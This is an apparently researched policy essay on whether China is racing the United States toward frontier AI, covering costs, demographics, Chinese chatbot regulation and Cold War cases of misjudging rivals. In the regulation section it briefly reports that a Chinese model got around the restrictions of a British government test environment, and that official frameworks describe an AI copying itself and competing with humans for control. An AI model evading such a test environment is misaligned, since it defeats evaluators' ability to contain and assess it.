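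Ageing is driving up government spending on health care and pensions, Rodrigo Valdes, who runs the IMF's fiscal department, told China's state news agency (Xinhua, *IMF official highlights mounting global fiscal challenges*, 2026). In the United States, where the working-age population is still growing, the CBO expects spending on Social Security and the main health programmes to rise from 11.2 percent of GDP in 2026 to 12.6 percent in 2036, partly because of ageing. The IMF expects China's growth to fall from 5 percent in 2025 to 3.4 percent in 2030, citing a shrinking labour force, poorer returns on investment and weaker productivity growth.

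Yet ageing countries have tended to automate faster. In *Demographics and Automation* (2022), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argued that middle-aged people do much of the manual work in factories, so companies install robots when such workers become scarce. They compared robot use across 60 countries from the early 1990s to the mid-2010s with changes in the ratio of workers aged 56 and over to those aged 21 to 55. To separate the effects of ageing from those of a strong economy, they also used past birth rates to predict how fast each workforce would age. Differences in ageing accounted for about 35 percent of the variation in robot adoption between countries. Within the United States, areas that aged faster attracted more companies that install robots.

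This is good evidence that ageing increases demand for industrial robots. It is much weaker evidence about AI, because the study covers a period before chatbots and a technology that replaces manual work more than mental work. Other causes, such as which industries a country has, also account for about two thirds of the variation between countries.

China had about 2.03 million factory robots in 2024, more than five times as many as the United States, according to CSIS. But it also has more than four times as many people of working age. Survey figures that CSIS quotes imply about 977 million in China and 220 million in the United States, or 2.1 robots per thousand working-age people in China and 1.8 in the United States. China's lead is therefore modest relative to its population, and ageing need not be the main cause of it. Labour is not generally scarce in China yet either, with youth unemployment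 above 17 percent when Singer wrote.

Where workers do become scarce, employers need affordable machines that can weld, lift and sort, and have little use for a model that sets a record on a mathematics test. Their demand therefore favours diffusion, as official incentives already do. Hangzhou gives developers 1 million yuan for making a model open source and 5 million for a product used in manufacturing or heavy industry, according to American Affairs. The industry ministry wants factories to be using three to five general-purpose industrial models and a thousand AI agents by 2027.

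Demand for labour-saving machines could still encourage frontier research indirectly. Some Chinese researchers believe that robots and self-driving cars, which learn by acting in the physical world, are the best route to AGI. A system that could do most of what people do would also be the most complete answer to a shortage of workers, and Alibaba's Eddie Wu makes much the same case for building AGI. But while ageing gives China a reason to want very capable AI eventually, it gives China hardly any reason to race for it, because a government worried about its workforce in 2050 has no special need to reach AGI a few months before the United States.

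### The cost of matching American spending

Matching the $650 billion that the four American companies plan to spend in 2026 would cost China 4.35 trillion yuan, at the exchange rate of about 6.69 yuan to the dollar implied by Global Times' figures. That is 3 percent of the 145.5 trillion yuan the IMF expects for China's GDP in 2026. The Bank of China's 1 trillion yuan over five years averages 200 billion a year, or 0.14 percent of GDP.

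For comparison, the atomic bomb and the Moon landings each cost the United States about 0.4 percent of GDP in their most expensive year, according to Deborah Stine's Congressional Research Service report *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009).

| Annual spending | Percent of the country's GDP |
|---|---|
| $650 billion in China | 3.0 |
| $650 billion in the United States | 2.0 |
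| Bank of China, yearly average | 0.14 |
| Manhattan Project, peak year | 0.4 |
| Apollo programme, peak year | 0.4 |

Matching American spending would take a share of China's economy more than seven times the peak share of either historical programme. The Bank of China's plan is only about a third of that peak share. A Chinese programme as large as Apollo relative to the economy would cost about 582 billion yuan ($87 billion) a year.

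China could find even the larger sum, $650 billion. Cash reports in *IMF keeps China 2026 GDP forecast*, a Reuters article, that the government spends about 4 percent of GDP on industrial subsidies and that the IMF has urged it to cut them to 2 percent. Beijing could move the 2 percent saved to AI, which would cover two thirds of the $650 billion without any new borrowing. China also saves more than it invests at home. Its surplus with the rest of the world, which the IMF puts at 3.1 percent of GDP for 2026, is about as large as the whole programme.

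If the government borrowed all the money for the programme each year for five years, it would add almost 22 trillion yuan of debt, or 12 percent of 2030 GDP. Augmented debt would then be around 166 percent of GDP, rather than the 154 percent the IMF expects, before counting interest or any growth from AI. At the 2025 rate of 1.8 percent, interest on the first year's borrowing would cost about 0.05 percent of GDP. Lenders might demand a higher rate if China borrowed on that scale, but it would have to rise a long way to make the programme unaffordable.

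Debt would have more influence on who paid. The central government owed 41.2 trillion yuan at the end of 2025, or 29 percent of GDP, while local governments owed 61.3 trillion even on the official count. Beijing could borrow for a national project far more easily than Henan or Guizhou. A squeeze on local budgets might therefore move AI spending towards the centre, which would make it easier to concentrate on one or two laboratories. However, Beijing might have to rescue local governments and banks in a financial crisis, which makes its low debt less reassuring. The IMF considers a deeper fall in the property market the main domestic danger to the economy. A crisis could take money from AI, or it could lead to a stimulus package that funds many data centres.

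The sums so far leave out the shortage of chips, which China can neither make nor import in sufficient numbers. At present, much of an extra 4 trillion yuan would only bid up their price. Using the exchange rate also overstates the cost of labour and construction, which are cheaper in China.

Debt and ageing could become real limits if the race lasted long enough or grew expensive enough. If American spending quadrupled to $2.6 trillion a year, matching it would take 12 percent of China's present GDP, nearly as much as the country's governments and their financing vehicles now borrow each year for all purposes. The American spending would itself be 8 percent of American GDP, and investors in the United States might stop funding it before Beijing ran out of credit.

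## Whether the need for political stability slows AI

China could pay for a much larger AI programme than it has, but its leaders might hold back for political reasons. AI could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power by spreading forbidden ideas, putting people out of work or escaping human control. If those fears slowed work on the most capable AI, the American government could expect some restraint from China without relying on its goodwill. Delays to chatbot releases alone would be very weak evidence of restraint in a race.

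### How a chatbot gets permission

China's main rules are in the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August 2023. A company that offers generative AI to the public must uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and keep out content such as incitement to subversion or separatism. If its service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, it must also carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities.

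Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, pieced together how filing works from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024. Companies usually go through two registrations. The first, which dates from earlier rules on recommendation algorithms, is largely a formality. For public chatbots, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, then requires a much harder one. The company submits a report on its own safety tests, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also gives officials accounts to try the model before release. If the officials don't like the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again. No company formally fails, but some may repeat the process for a long time.

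Scholars disagree about whether registration amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang reports that, according to lawyers, many companies now only have to register their assessments. Matt Sheehan argues that regulators turned registration into something like licensing by refusing to accept a registration until the model satisfied them. For public chatbots, the lawyers' accounts of repeated testing support Sheehan's view.

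However, the rules exempt companies and institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. According to PwC's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the draft covered anyone who "develops and uses" such products to serve the public, but the final version dropped "develops" and added the exemption. DeepSeek can therefore train a model of any size without filing it under these rules, as long as it does not offer the model to the public there.

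### What the wait cost Baidu

Baidu announced its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until 31 August, nine months after ChatGPT came out. Ernie's waiting list had grown to about 1.2 million by the time Baidu stopped disclosing the number, according to The National's *Baidu's ChatGPT-like Ernie bot leads public release of generative AI apps* (2023). Baidu got approval about two weeks after the government's rules on generative AI took effect, so it had spent most of the five months since its announcement waiting for the government to write them.

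ChinaTalk's Skeptic treats the episode as a sign that Beijing will slow the deployment of AI to protect social stability. But Baidu kept developing Ernie in the meantime. It built the model into its search engine and other products, some of which gained market share, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Baidu AI bot gets Chinese regulatory OK* (2023). By August, Baidu was training Ernie at three times its March throughput, according to Engadget's *Baidu opens up its ERNIE generative AI to the public*. The delay did slow Baidu's progress somewhat, because the company expected public use to help it improve the chatbot faster.

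### Faster approval, more duties

Approvals have sped up since then. The first two totals below come from Cui (2025), a China Daily report; the third comes from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026); and the last comes from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

| End of | Services filed so far | Average added per month since the previous date |
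|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | |
| December 2024 | 302 | 20 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 37 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 50 |

Regulators publish only successful filings, so the rise may mean that more companies applied, not that approval became easier. Waiting times are more informative. In February 2026, the city of Beijing announced that its average wait had fallen from four months to two after officials began advising companies individually (*The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). Two months is still a real delay when the best Chinese model is only about three months behind the best American one, though a company can work on its next model while it waits.

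Meanwhile, companies now have more duties. They have had to label AI-generated content since September 2025. In November 2025 Beijing formalised rules that require them to train chatbots on data filtered for politically sensitive material and to give each chatbot an ideological test before release, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule*. Rules on humanlike chatbots took effect in July 2026. That month the CAC announced that the first stage of a clean-up campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to *人工智能月刊*, a monthly bulletin from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree.

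Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, judge that Chinese AI companies face perhaps the heaviest compliance burden in the world, but that regulators have spent three years simplifying the process to protect China's competitiveness. Regulation and competitiveness conflicted in the draft rules on humanlike chatbots, which would have required companies to get each user's separate consent before training a model on that user's conversations. Existing standards let companies collect this data unless the user opts out, and almost all of them train on it. Singer and Sheehan expected regulators to soften or remove the requirement because it would damage the industry so much.

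In October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed a different kind of control, which would require companies to register before exporting any of 23 AI technologies, including large models, agents and computing clusters, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) explains that foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps and websites, but a company would need clearance to license a model for use on overseas servers. DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, completed registration within a week of the proposal. The proposal would let the ministries control who gets Chinese models, but it would not stop companies from training better ones.

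### The crackdown and its reversal

The party has shown that it will hurt its own technology companies to keep control of them. According to *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), between 2020 and 2022 regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, at the last minute. They also fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices, investigated the ride-hailing company Didi immediately after it listed in the United States, and devastated a for-profit tutoring industry worth tens of billions of dollars.

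Conditions then changed quickly. In late 2022 the United States restricted chip exports, ChatGPT showed that Chinese developers had fallen behind, and people in several cities protested against pandemic lockdowns. The economy grew by only 3.1 percent that year, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023. The CAC's draft rules of April 2023 still required companies to ensure that all their training data and output were true, accurate, objective and diverse, which no developer could do. Scholars published objections and Baidu lobbied quietly. The final version, three months later, only required companies to take "effective measures" to improve their training data in these respects.

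Singer and Sheehan see a cycle in which China's leaders loosen control to get growth when they feel technologically weak and tighten it when they feel strong. One crackdown and one reversal, with a pandemic in between, are weak evidence of a cycle. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 also made the next shift hard to predict, because China's AI companies looked strong while its economy looked weak. Since then Beijing has both tightened and loosened control, adding requirements while approving services faster.

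The crackdown is less reassuring for Washington than it first appears. According to Singer and Sheehan, many in the party believed at the time that China had caught up with the United States in important areas of AI, and that regulation would not hold the technology back. The economy also grew by 8.4 percent in 2021. The party gave up company profits when it thought the economy and China's position in AI could withstand the loss. It did not knowingly accept second place in AI, and it relaxed its rules within months of finding itself behind. If that pattern holds, concern for political stability will slow Chinese AI least when China is trying hardest to catch up.

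### Whether a party that wants control would fear AI

One argument for expecting China's Communist Party to stop short of building superintelligence is that it does not tolerate an independent newspaper or trade union, so it is unlikely to tolerate a machine more capable than itself. The Wall Street Journal report, excerpted in Political Wire's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule* (2025), describes officials who fear that even today's chatbots could lead people to question party rule.

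But controlling what people learn from AI is different from controlling what AI does. A censor can check whether a chatbot discusses the Tiananmen Square protests without finding out whether it would resist being switched off, so a company could satisfy the censors and still build a dangerous system. All the lawyers Bit Wise interviewed expected official tests to focus mainly on content.

Chinese regulators have also started to address the second problem. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters story, traces their response through official documents. A framework issued under the CAC's guidance in September 2024 first described a future AI that acquires resources, copies itself and competes with humans for control. The 2025 version added a sudden leap in intelligence. Guidelines on AI agents issued in May 2026 go further than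 the party's essays of autumn 2026, because they require developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. But none of these documents calls for companies to stop making their models more capable. Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British government test environment in August, yet the company had a stronger version on the market by December.

AI also helps the party to rule. Chinese police and local governments use facial recognition widely, and officials have used DeepSeek's models to help search for missing people. Chatbots can spread the official line as well as undermine it. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes tests in which three Chinese chatbots repeated the government's position, sometimes word for word, when asked about the legitimacy of one-party rule. Another reason censors may have relaxed a little, Singer and Sheehan suggest,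 is that a chatbot's political slip reaches one user, whereas a social media post can reach millions.

Bequelin (2026) adds a historical reason in *Shooting the Suns*. China's leaders have relied on science since 1978 to lift the country out of poverty and protect it from foreign powers, and most citizens have seen their lives improve. A party that takes credit for technological progress would find it awkward to halt AI development.

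These benefits explain why the party wants AI, but not why it would race for the most capable kind, since facial recognition and obedient chatbots do not require superintelligence. The party's treatment of DeepSeek is a better guide to how it would handle a company close to the frontier. After DeepSeek's breakthrough, provincial officials reportedly began screening its would-be investors and told headhunters to leave its staff alone, and some employees gave up their passports. The officials treated DeepSeek as something valuable that foreigners might take, whereas if they had feared the technology itself, they would have limited what the company could build.

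The party could therefore react to very powerful AI by taking charge of it. Beijing could then stop a dangerous project, which it might not be able to do if the work were spread across a dozen private laboratories. But it could also concentrate the country's AI chips on one project, so the party's desire for control could either slow AI development or speed it up.

### Jobs and unrest

Job losses could worry the party sooner. Sheehan finds in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that fear that AI will cause lasting unemployment has risen sharply in China over two years, among ordinary people, policy experts and, as far as outsiders can tell, senior officials. The party also worries about the public's anxiety, and has reason to, because the protests of 2022 drew partly on economic frustration.

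Beijing has so far tried to manage the effects without slowing adoption. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of news reports from November, describes plans to monitor how AI affects employment and to protect displaced workers. Like "AI+", the May guidelines on AI agents aim for 70 percent adoption by 2027, here across major industries, according to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*. High-risk fields such as health care will have mandatory standards and product recalls, while low-risk fields will regulate themselves.

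A government that feared unrest above all would not set such a target, or would set it lower. China's government may change its mind if layoffs spread. Singer warns in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that China might be the first country to face large disruptions to its labour market, because it is spreading AI so quickly. But officials who wanted to protect jobs would first slow AI's use in offices and factories, where it replaces people. DeepSeek's research puts hardly anyone out of work until companies adopt the results. Fear of unemployment could therefore slow "AI+" for years while frontier research carried on.

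### American politics as seen from Beijing

An analyst in Beijing could similarly argue that domestic politics will hold the United States back. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted against data centres in nearly all local ballot measures on the subject. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026), and the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

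Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026). Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. The analyst could also cite the 2023 poll on fear of extinction from AI.

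This evidence would mislead the analyst much as Chinese censorship can mislead an American. Opponents of data centres mostly complain about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026). They may object just as strongly to a data centre that streams films. Most Americans also don't seem to expect extremely capable AI soon. In Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026), 39 percent of American adults surveyed expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91 percent of the Anthropic staff who responded.

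The votes also bind only the places that held them, so a company turned away from one county can try another. Building has continued on a huge scale, and the economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), expects it to be among the largest peacetime investment booms in American history. A month is too short to judge the effect of the votes, and companies will face longer delays and higher costs if enough places follow. For now, the International Energy Agency emphasises other limits, namely slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment.

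The Sanders and Casar bill is different because it targets frontier development itself. No comparable proposal has publicly appeared in China's legislature. But the bill has not become law, and President Trump, who could veto it, opposes regulation that might slow American companies. An analyst in Beijing should treat the bill as some evidence of where American politics could go, but as very little evidence of what American laboratories will do next year.

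### Europe and Russia

The European Union has some of the world's most extensive AI legislation, but fear of falling behind has made it less willing to regulate. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The same amendment banned apps that create fake nude images, so lawmakers were still willing to restrict particular uses. European leaders now talk mainly about catching up, and plan seven large computing centres costing about €30 billion.

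In July 2026, Russia's lower house passed a bill to regulate AI, according to the Merits & Tree bulletin. The bill may affect Russian companies, but it can hardly slow frontier AI development, because Russia has no frontier developer.

### Limits on release and limits on training

Domestic politics has delayed the release of Chinese chatbots and may change where American companies put their data centres, but cases in which it slowed frontier development are harder to find. The most likely is China's crackdown on technology companies, which may have deterred investors and founders from taking more risks. It ended just as ChatGPT showed how far behind China was. But ChatGPT also caught many American technology companies unprepared, though they had faced no such crackdown.

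Rules on release can also slow development indirectly. A chatbot that reaches the public late earns less money and gives its maker less data to learn from, and filtering training data for political content takes work. Even so, Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of the American leaders, with far fewer chips.

Beijing may soon go further. In November 2026, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026). AiSeek's summary also describes standards that start with development, but gives no timetable. The standards will matter little to a race if they only improve the existing tests before release. But if they require a laboratory to pass a safety test before it trains a larger model, China will have accepted a limit on frontier development,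 and foreign governments could watch China enforce it.

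## Past cases of misjudging a rival's drive

Governments have often had to judge how hard a rival was working on a powerful technology from its statements, factories and budgets. Archives, defectors and satellite photographs have since revealed mistakes in both directions. A government that overestimates a rival's drive may race against a state that is not racing, and one that underestimates it may discover a large programme years too late.

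### The German atomic bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. Germany also had Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists, and a strong chemical industry. On the evidence they had, many Allied scientists reasonably feared that Germany was ahead.

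In early 1942 the German army concluded that an atomic bomb would come too late to affect the war, and handed the research to a civilian council. German physicists kept working on small experimental reactors, none of which sustained a chain reaction. The United States began a full-scale programme, the Manhattan Project, that year.

British intelligence had largely concluded by early 1944 that Germany had no large nuclear programme, but the Americans wanted firmer proof. They got it in November 1944 from the Alsos mission, an American unit that followed the advancing armies to look for German nuclear research. In Strasbourg the mission found the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. Its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and was not close to having one.

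The Manhattan Project continued almost unchanged after news that Germany had given up on building a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, is the only scientist known to have quit because of that news. In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled that some colleagues wanted to find out whether the bomb would work, while others hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan. The United States tested the bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

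Fear of Germany helped start the Manhattan Project, but by late 1944 the project no longer depended on that fear. An American AI programme justified by the belief that China is racing could also continue after good evidence showed that China was not, because the companies running it have commercial reasons to keep going.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch the satellite Sputnik. That December, American intelligence analysts expected the Soviets to have up to ten prototype ICBMs ready for use by mid-1959. By August 1958 their forecast had grown to 100 in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the danger of a "missile gap".

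In September 1961, photographs from the first American spy satellites led the intelligence agencies to cut their estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25. Even that was too high, as historians usually count four. In October, Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric publicly announced that the United States had the stronger nuclear force.

American analysts knew a good deal about what Soviet factories could produce but very little about what Soviet leaders had ordered. Nikita Khrushchev deliberately misled them further by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. He could have built more ICBMs than he did, but his first model was huge, took hours to fuel and needed an exposed launch pad, so he ordered only a few and waited for a better one.

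By 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs. Many historians think Soviet inferiority in missiles was one reason Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962, and it probably also encouraged the Soviet buildup that followed. By overestimating Soviet missile forces, the United States may therefore have helped cause the race it wrongly believed was already under way.

### Soviet programmes that outsiders underestimated

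American forecasts of Soviet missile numbers then became too low. In April 1965 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told a magazine that the Soviet leaders had decided they had lost the quantitative race and were not trying to compete. The Soviet Union then had fewer than 300 ICBMs. It overtook the United States in ICBMs around 1970 and soon had about 1,500.

In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared the forecasts that defence secretaries had given Congress with the missiles and bombers the Soviet Union later deployed. Most forecasts were too low, and in many cases the Soviets exceeded even the top of the predicted range. Critics pointed out that he had left out missile defences. In the same years, American officials had expected a nationwide missile defence system that the Soviet Union never built.

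A government can have good information about what a rival has built and still misjudge when the rival will stop. Satellites could photograph Soviet missile silos while the Soviets were still digging them, so Washington had a fairly good count of existing missiles. Its forecasts failed because analysts assumed that the Soviet Union would stop before it matched the American force.

The Soviet Union misled the public about its Moon programme more than it misled governments. Kennedy committed the United States to a landing in May 1961, but the Soviet leadership approved its own landing programme only in August 1964. Its giant N1 rocket failed in all four test launches between 1969 and 1972, and Soviet leaders cancelled the programme in 1974. After the American landing, Soviet officials denied that they had been in a race, and many people in the West believed them. American intelligence agencies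 knew the denials were false because satellites had photographed the rocket and its launch pads. Soviet newspapers and engineers first described the programme openly in 1989.

In 1962, an analyst could have correctly said that the Soviet Union had no approved plan to land people on the Moon. By 1964 it had one, and the American programme was a major reason.

The most serious underestimate concerned biological weapons. President Nixon renounced them in November 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned them worldwide but included no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it, but within about two years its leaders set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug company that gave cover to a much larger weapons programme. At its height the programme employed perhaps 60,000 people.

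In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and some respected American scientists found the explanation plausible. American intelligence suspected that the source was a weapons plant, but Western governments did not understand the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

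Soviet biologists had promoted the biological weapons programme partly because military money would help them catch up in genetics. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues believed the United States was secretly continuing its own programme. The United States really had renounced biological weapons, but this did not reassure the Soviet scientists because they could not check it. An American AI slowdown would have the same weakness if Beijing could not see what American laboratories were doing.

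### The Soviet defence burden

The Soviet Union kept up its arms programmes with an economy much smaller than America's. In the early 1970s the CIA thought that defence took 6 to 8 percent of Soviet national output. In 1976 it raised the estimate to between 11 and 13 percent, about twice the American share, because it had found that Soviet factories were much less efficient than it had thought and the same weapons therefore cost the country far more. Soviet leaders evidently wanted those weapons more than the earlier estimate had implied. In the 1980s the CIA put the share at 15 percent or more.

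China would need to spend 3 percent of its GDP to match American AI spending, which is a quarter or less of the share the Soviet Union spent on defence. A state willing to hold down its people's living standards can pay for a race like that for decades. The cost contributed to the Soviet Union's economic troubles, but an American who expected in 1965 that poverty would end Soviet arms programmes would have had to wait more than twenty years.

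Xi appears to think post-Soviet Russia was right to prioritise nuclear weapons while its economy declined, even though it had to "tighten its belt". A professor at the Chinese missile force's college reported this view, according to *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (Zhao, 2024). The report is evidence that economic trouble would not stop Xi from building something he considered essential to China's security. He has not said publicly that he considers AGI essential.

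Despite large budgets and many good mathematicians, the Soviet Union fell further behind in computing after its leaders decided in the late 1960s to copy IBM's computers. Western export controls and poor manufacturing quality held it back. Frontier AI depends on advanced chips, so Soviet computing is in some ways a closer comparison than Soviet missiles. But China is far better at manufacturing than the Soviet Union was, and its AI laboratories are only months behind the leading ones.

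### China's decades of nuclear restraint

China tested its first atomic bomb in 1964 but kept a much smaller arsenal than the United States or Russia for more than half a century. It had about 290 warheads in 2019, according to *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026), and most were on missiles that could not reach the continental United States.

China's early leaders thought a small nuclear force was enough. Premier Zhou Enlai said in 1957 that the force "should not be large", and Mao told the Soviet ambassador a year later that four hydrogen bombs could destroy a country like West Germany. Zhang writes that China stopped adding to its force and producing nuclear material in the 1980s, once it could strike back at Soviet cities. *China's Search for Assured Retaliation*, a 2010 article by Taylor Fravel and Evan Medeiros, calls this idea "assured retaliation", which means deterring an attack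 by being able to survive it and do unacceptable damage in return.

A country with this aim can ignore how many warheads its rival has, as long as enough of its own would survive an attack. AI may offer no such stopping point. If superintelligence gave its first owner a decisive advantage, a good but slower programme would not protect China as a few surviving missiles could. But if AI's benefits come mainly from wide use, China could be content with models a few months behind the best.

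Poverty may explain why China's nuclear arsenal was small in the 1960s, but it explains less after 2010, when China had the world's second-largest economy. Zhao (2021), in *What's Driving China's Nuclear Buildup?*, writes that China had seemed to avoid a massive buildup because its leaders had "other more important priorities" and saw no immediate threat from abroad. At least in its later years, this restraint was a choice, and it ended when the reasons for it no longer held.

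American forecasters expected it to end much sooner. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) lists past predictions by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and the Pentagon. The table compares these, and a Pentagon forecast from 2020, with later counts.

| Forecast | Predicted Chinese warheads | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| DIA, 1984 | More than 800 by 1994 | Still only in the low 200s in 2020, according to the Pentagon |
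| DIA, 1999 | More than 460 by 2020 | Low 200s |
| Pentagon, 2020 | At least twice the low 200s by 2030 | More than 400 by 2022 |
| Pentagon, 2021 | 700 by 2027 and up to 1,000 by 2030 | About 620 in January 2026 |
| Pentagon, 2022 | About 1,500 by 2035 | Not known; the Pentagon has stopped repeating the figure |

For more than thirty years, people who expected China to show restraint in building nuclear weapons made better forecasts than those who did not. In an older note, written when it estimated China's stockpile at about 200 warheads, the Federation of American Scientists called past American projections "highly inflated and inaccurate". Zhang once estimated the stockpile at about 170 warheads and found no convincing evidence that it had grown significantly.

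### The buildup since 2020

In March 2020 China began digging three large fields of missile silos in its northern deserts, with room for 320 missiles. For decades before that, it had kept only about twenty ICBMs in silos. Researchers outside government, including a team at the Federation of American Scientists, revealed the fields to the public in 2021. Chinese state media said the silos were windmills. According to Zhao, several Chinese security experts privately asked him whether this was true.

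The newest estimates put the stockpile at about 620 warheads. This is slightly more than double Zhang's figure for 2019 but nearly three times the Pentagon's for 2020, so the apparent growth depends partly on which earlier estimate is used. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the stockpile grew from around 600 to 620 warheads during 2025. This does not independently confirm the estimate by Kristensen and colleagues, because both have the same lead authors.

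Even the current size of China's arsenal is uncertain. Kristensen and colleagues can reach the Pentagon's figure of more than 600 warheads only by assigning up to 160 of them to the new silos. The Pentagon believes that China has loaded more than 100 of the silos, but commercial satellite images show no widespread loading. According to American intelligence reports, corruption left some silos with lids that did not work properly. Most Chinese warheads are stored away from their missiles.

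Some alarming forecasts of China's nuclear arsenal have been wrong, even though China has abandoned its earlier restraint. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, argues that the Pentagon has assessed China's nuclear growth poorly, and quotes General Anthony Cotton saying in 2025 that China "has outpaced every previous estimate". China outpaced the 2020 forecast by about eight years. But it fell far short of the 1984 and 1999 forecasts, and it would have to speed up again to have 700 warheads by 2027. The Pentagon reported slower production in 2024 but still expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. China would have to add about 76 a year to have that many by the end of 2030, and it added roughly 20 in 2025.

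In November 2026 President Trump warned that China could catch up with the American arsenal within ten years, according to Outlook India's *Trump Warns Beijing Will Catch US ‘Within 10 Years’ In Nuclear Weapons* (2026). To match the more than 3,000 warheads in the US military stockpile by then, China would have to add at least about 240 a year, over three times the pace needed to meet the Pentagon's forecast. Kristensen and colleagues find no evidence that the present expansion will lead to parity.

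China's official position has hardly changed. In November 2025 the government again promised to stay out of any nuclear arms race and to have no more nuclear weapons than its security requires. It has never said how many warheads that means, so it could triple the arsenal without formally breaking this promise. Promises not to compete without limit in AI are just as vague.

### Why the restraint ended

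Zhang argues that China still follows its old strategy but now applies it to a different adversary. China's force of the 1980s could retaliate against the Soviet Union but hardly at all against the United States, which was then almost an ally. After 2011 Beijing came to see the United States as its main adversary. China's small force then looked inadequate against American missile defences and weapons that could destroy Chinese missiles before launch. Zhang says Chinese leaders set the scale of the new force during Xi's military reforms of 2015 and 2016.

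Fravel, Hiim and Trøan (2023) offer a related explanation in *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma*. They describe a security dilemma in which conventional and nuclear forces are entangled, so China's worries about one kind of American force affect its decisions about the other.

Zhao thinks politics mattered more than these military calculations. In his account, Xi expected American hostility to grow as China became stronger, and believed a more impressive arsenal would make Washington treat China with more respect. Xi told missile officers in December 2012 to build a "powerful" force, raised their branch to a full military service in 2015, and told it in 2016 to move faster. In March 2021, as relations with the West worsened, he called for the buildup to accelerate.

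Zhao gives several reasons to doubt the purely military explanation. China did not greatly expand its forces after President Reagan announced a missile defence programme in 1983, or after the United States left the treaty limiting such defences in 2002. Missiles that can manoeuvre are also a cheaper way to get past missile defences than hundreds of silos. And if American weapons had been the main cause, Beijing could have said so and put pressure on Washington, but it denied the buildup instead.

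Zhang's account can answer some of this. The United States was not yet China's main adversary in 1983 or 2002, so its missile defences worried Beijing less. Having many silos does make China's missiles harder to destroy on the ground, as Zhao accepts. The denials are harder to explain, although a government might also hide a defensive buildup until it was far enough along.

Some American officials instead think that China wants nuclear parity with the United States, or wants to use its weapons to coerce its neighbours. The size of the buildup only weakly supports the parity explanation. It does not rule out coercion, because China could threaten its neighbours with far fewer weapons than the United States has.

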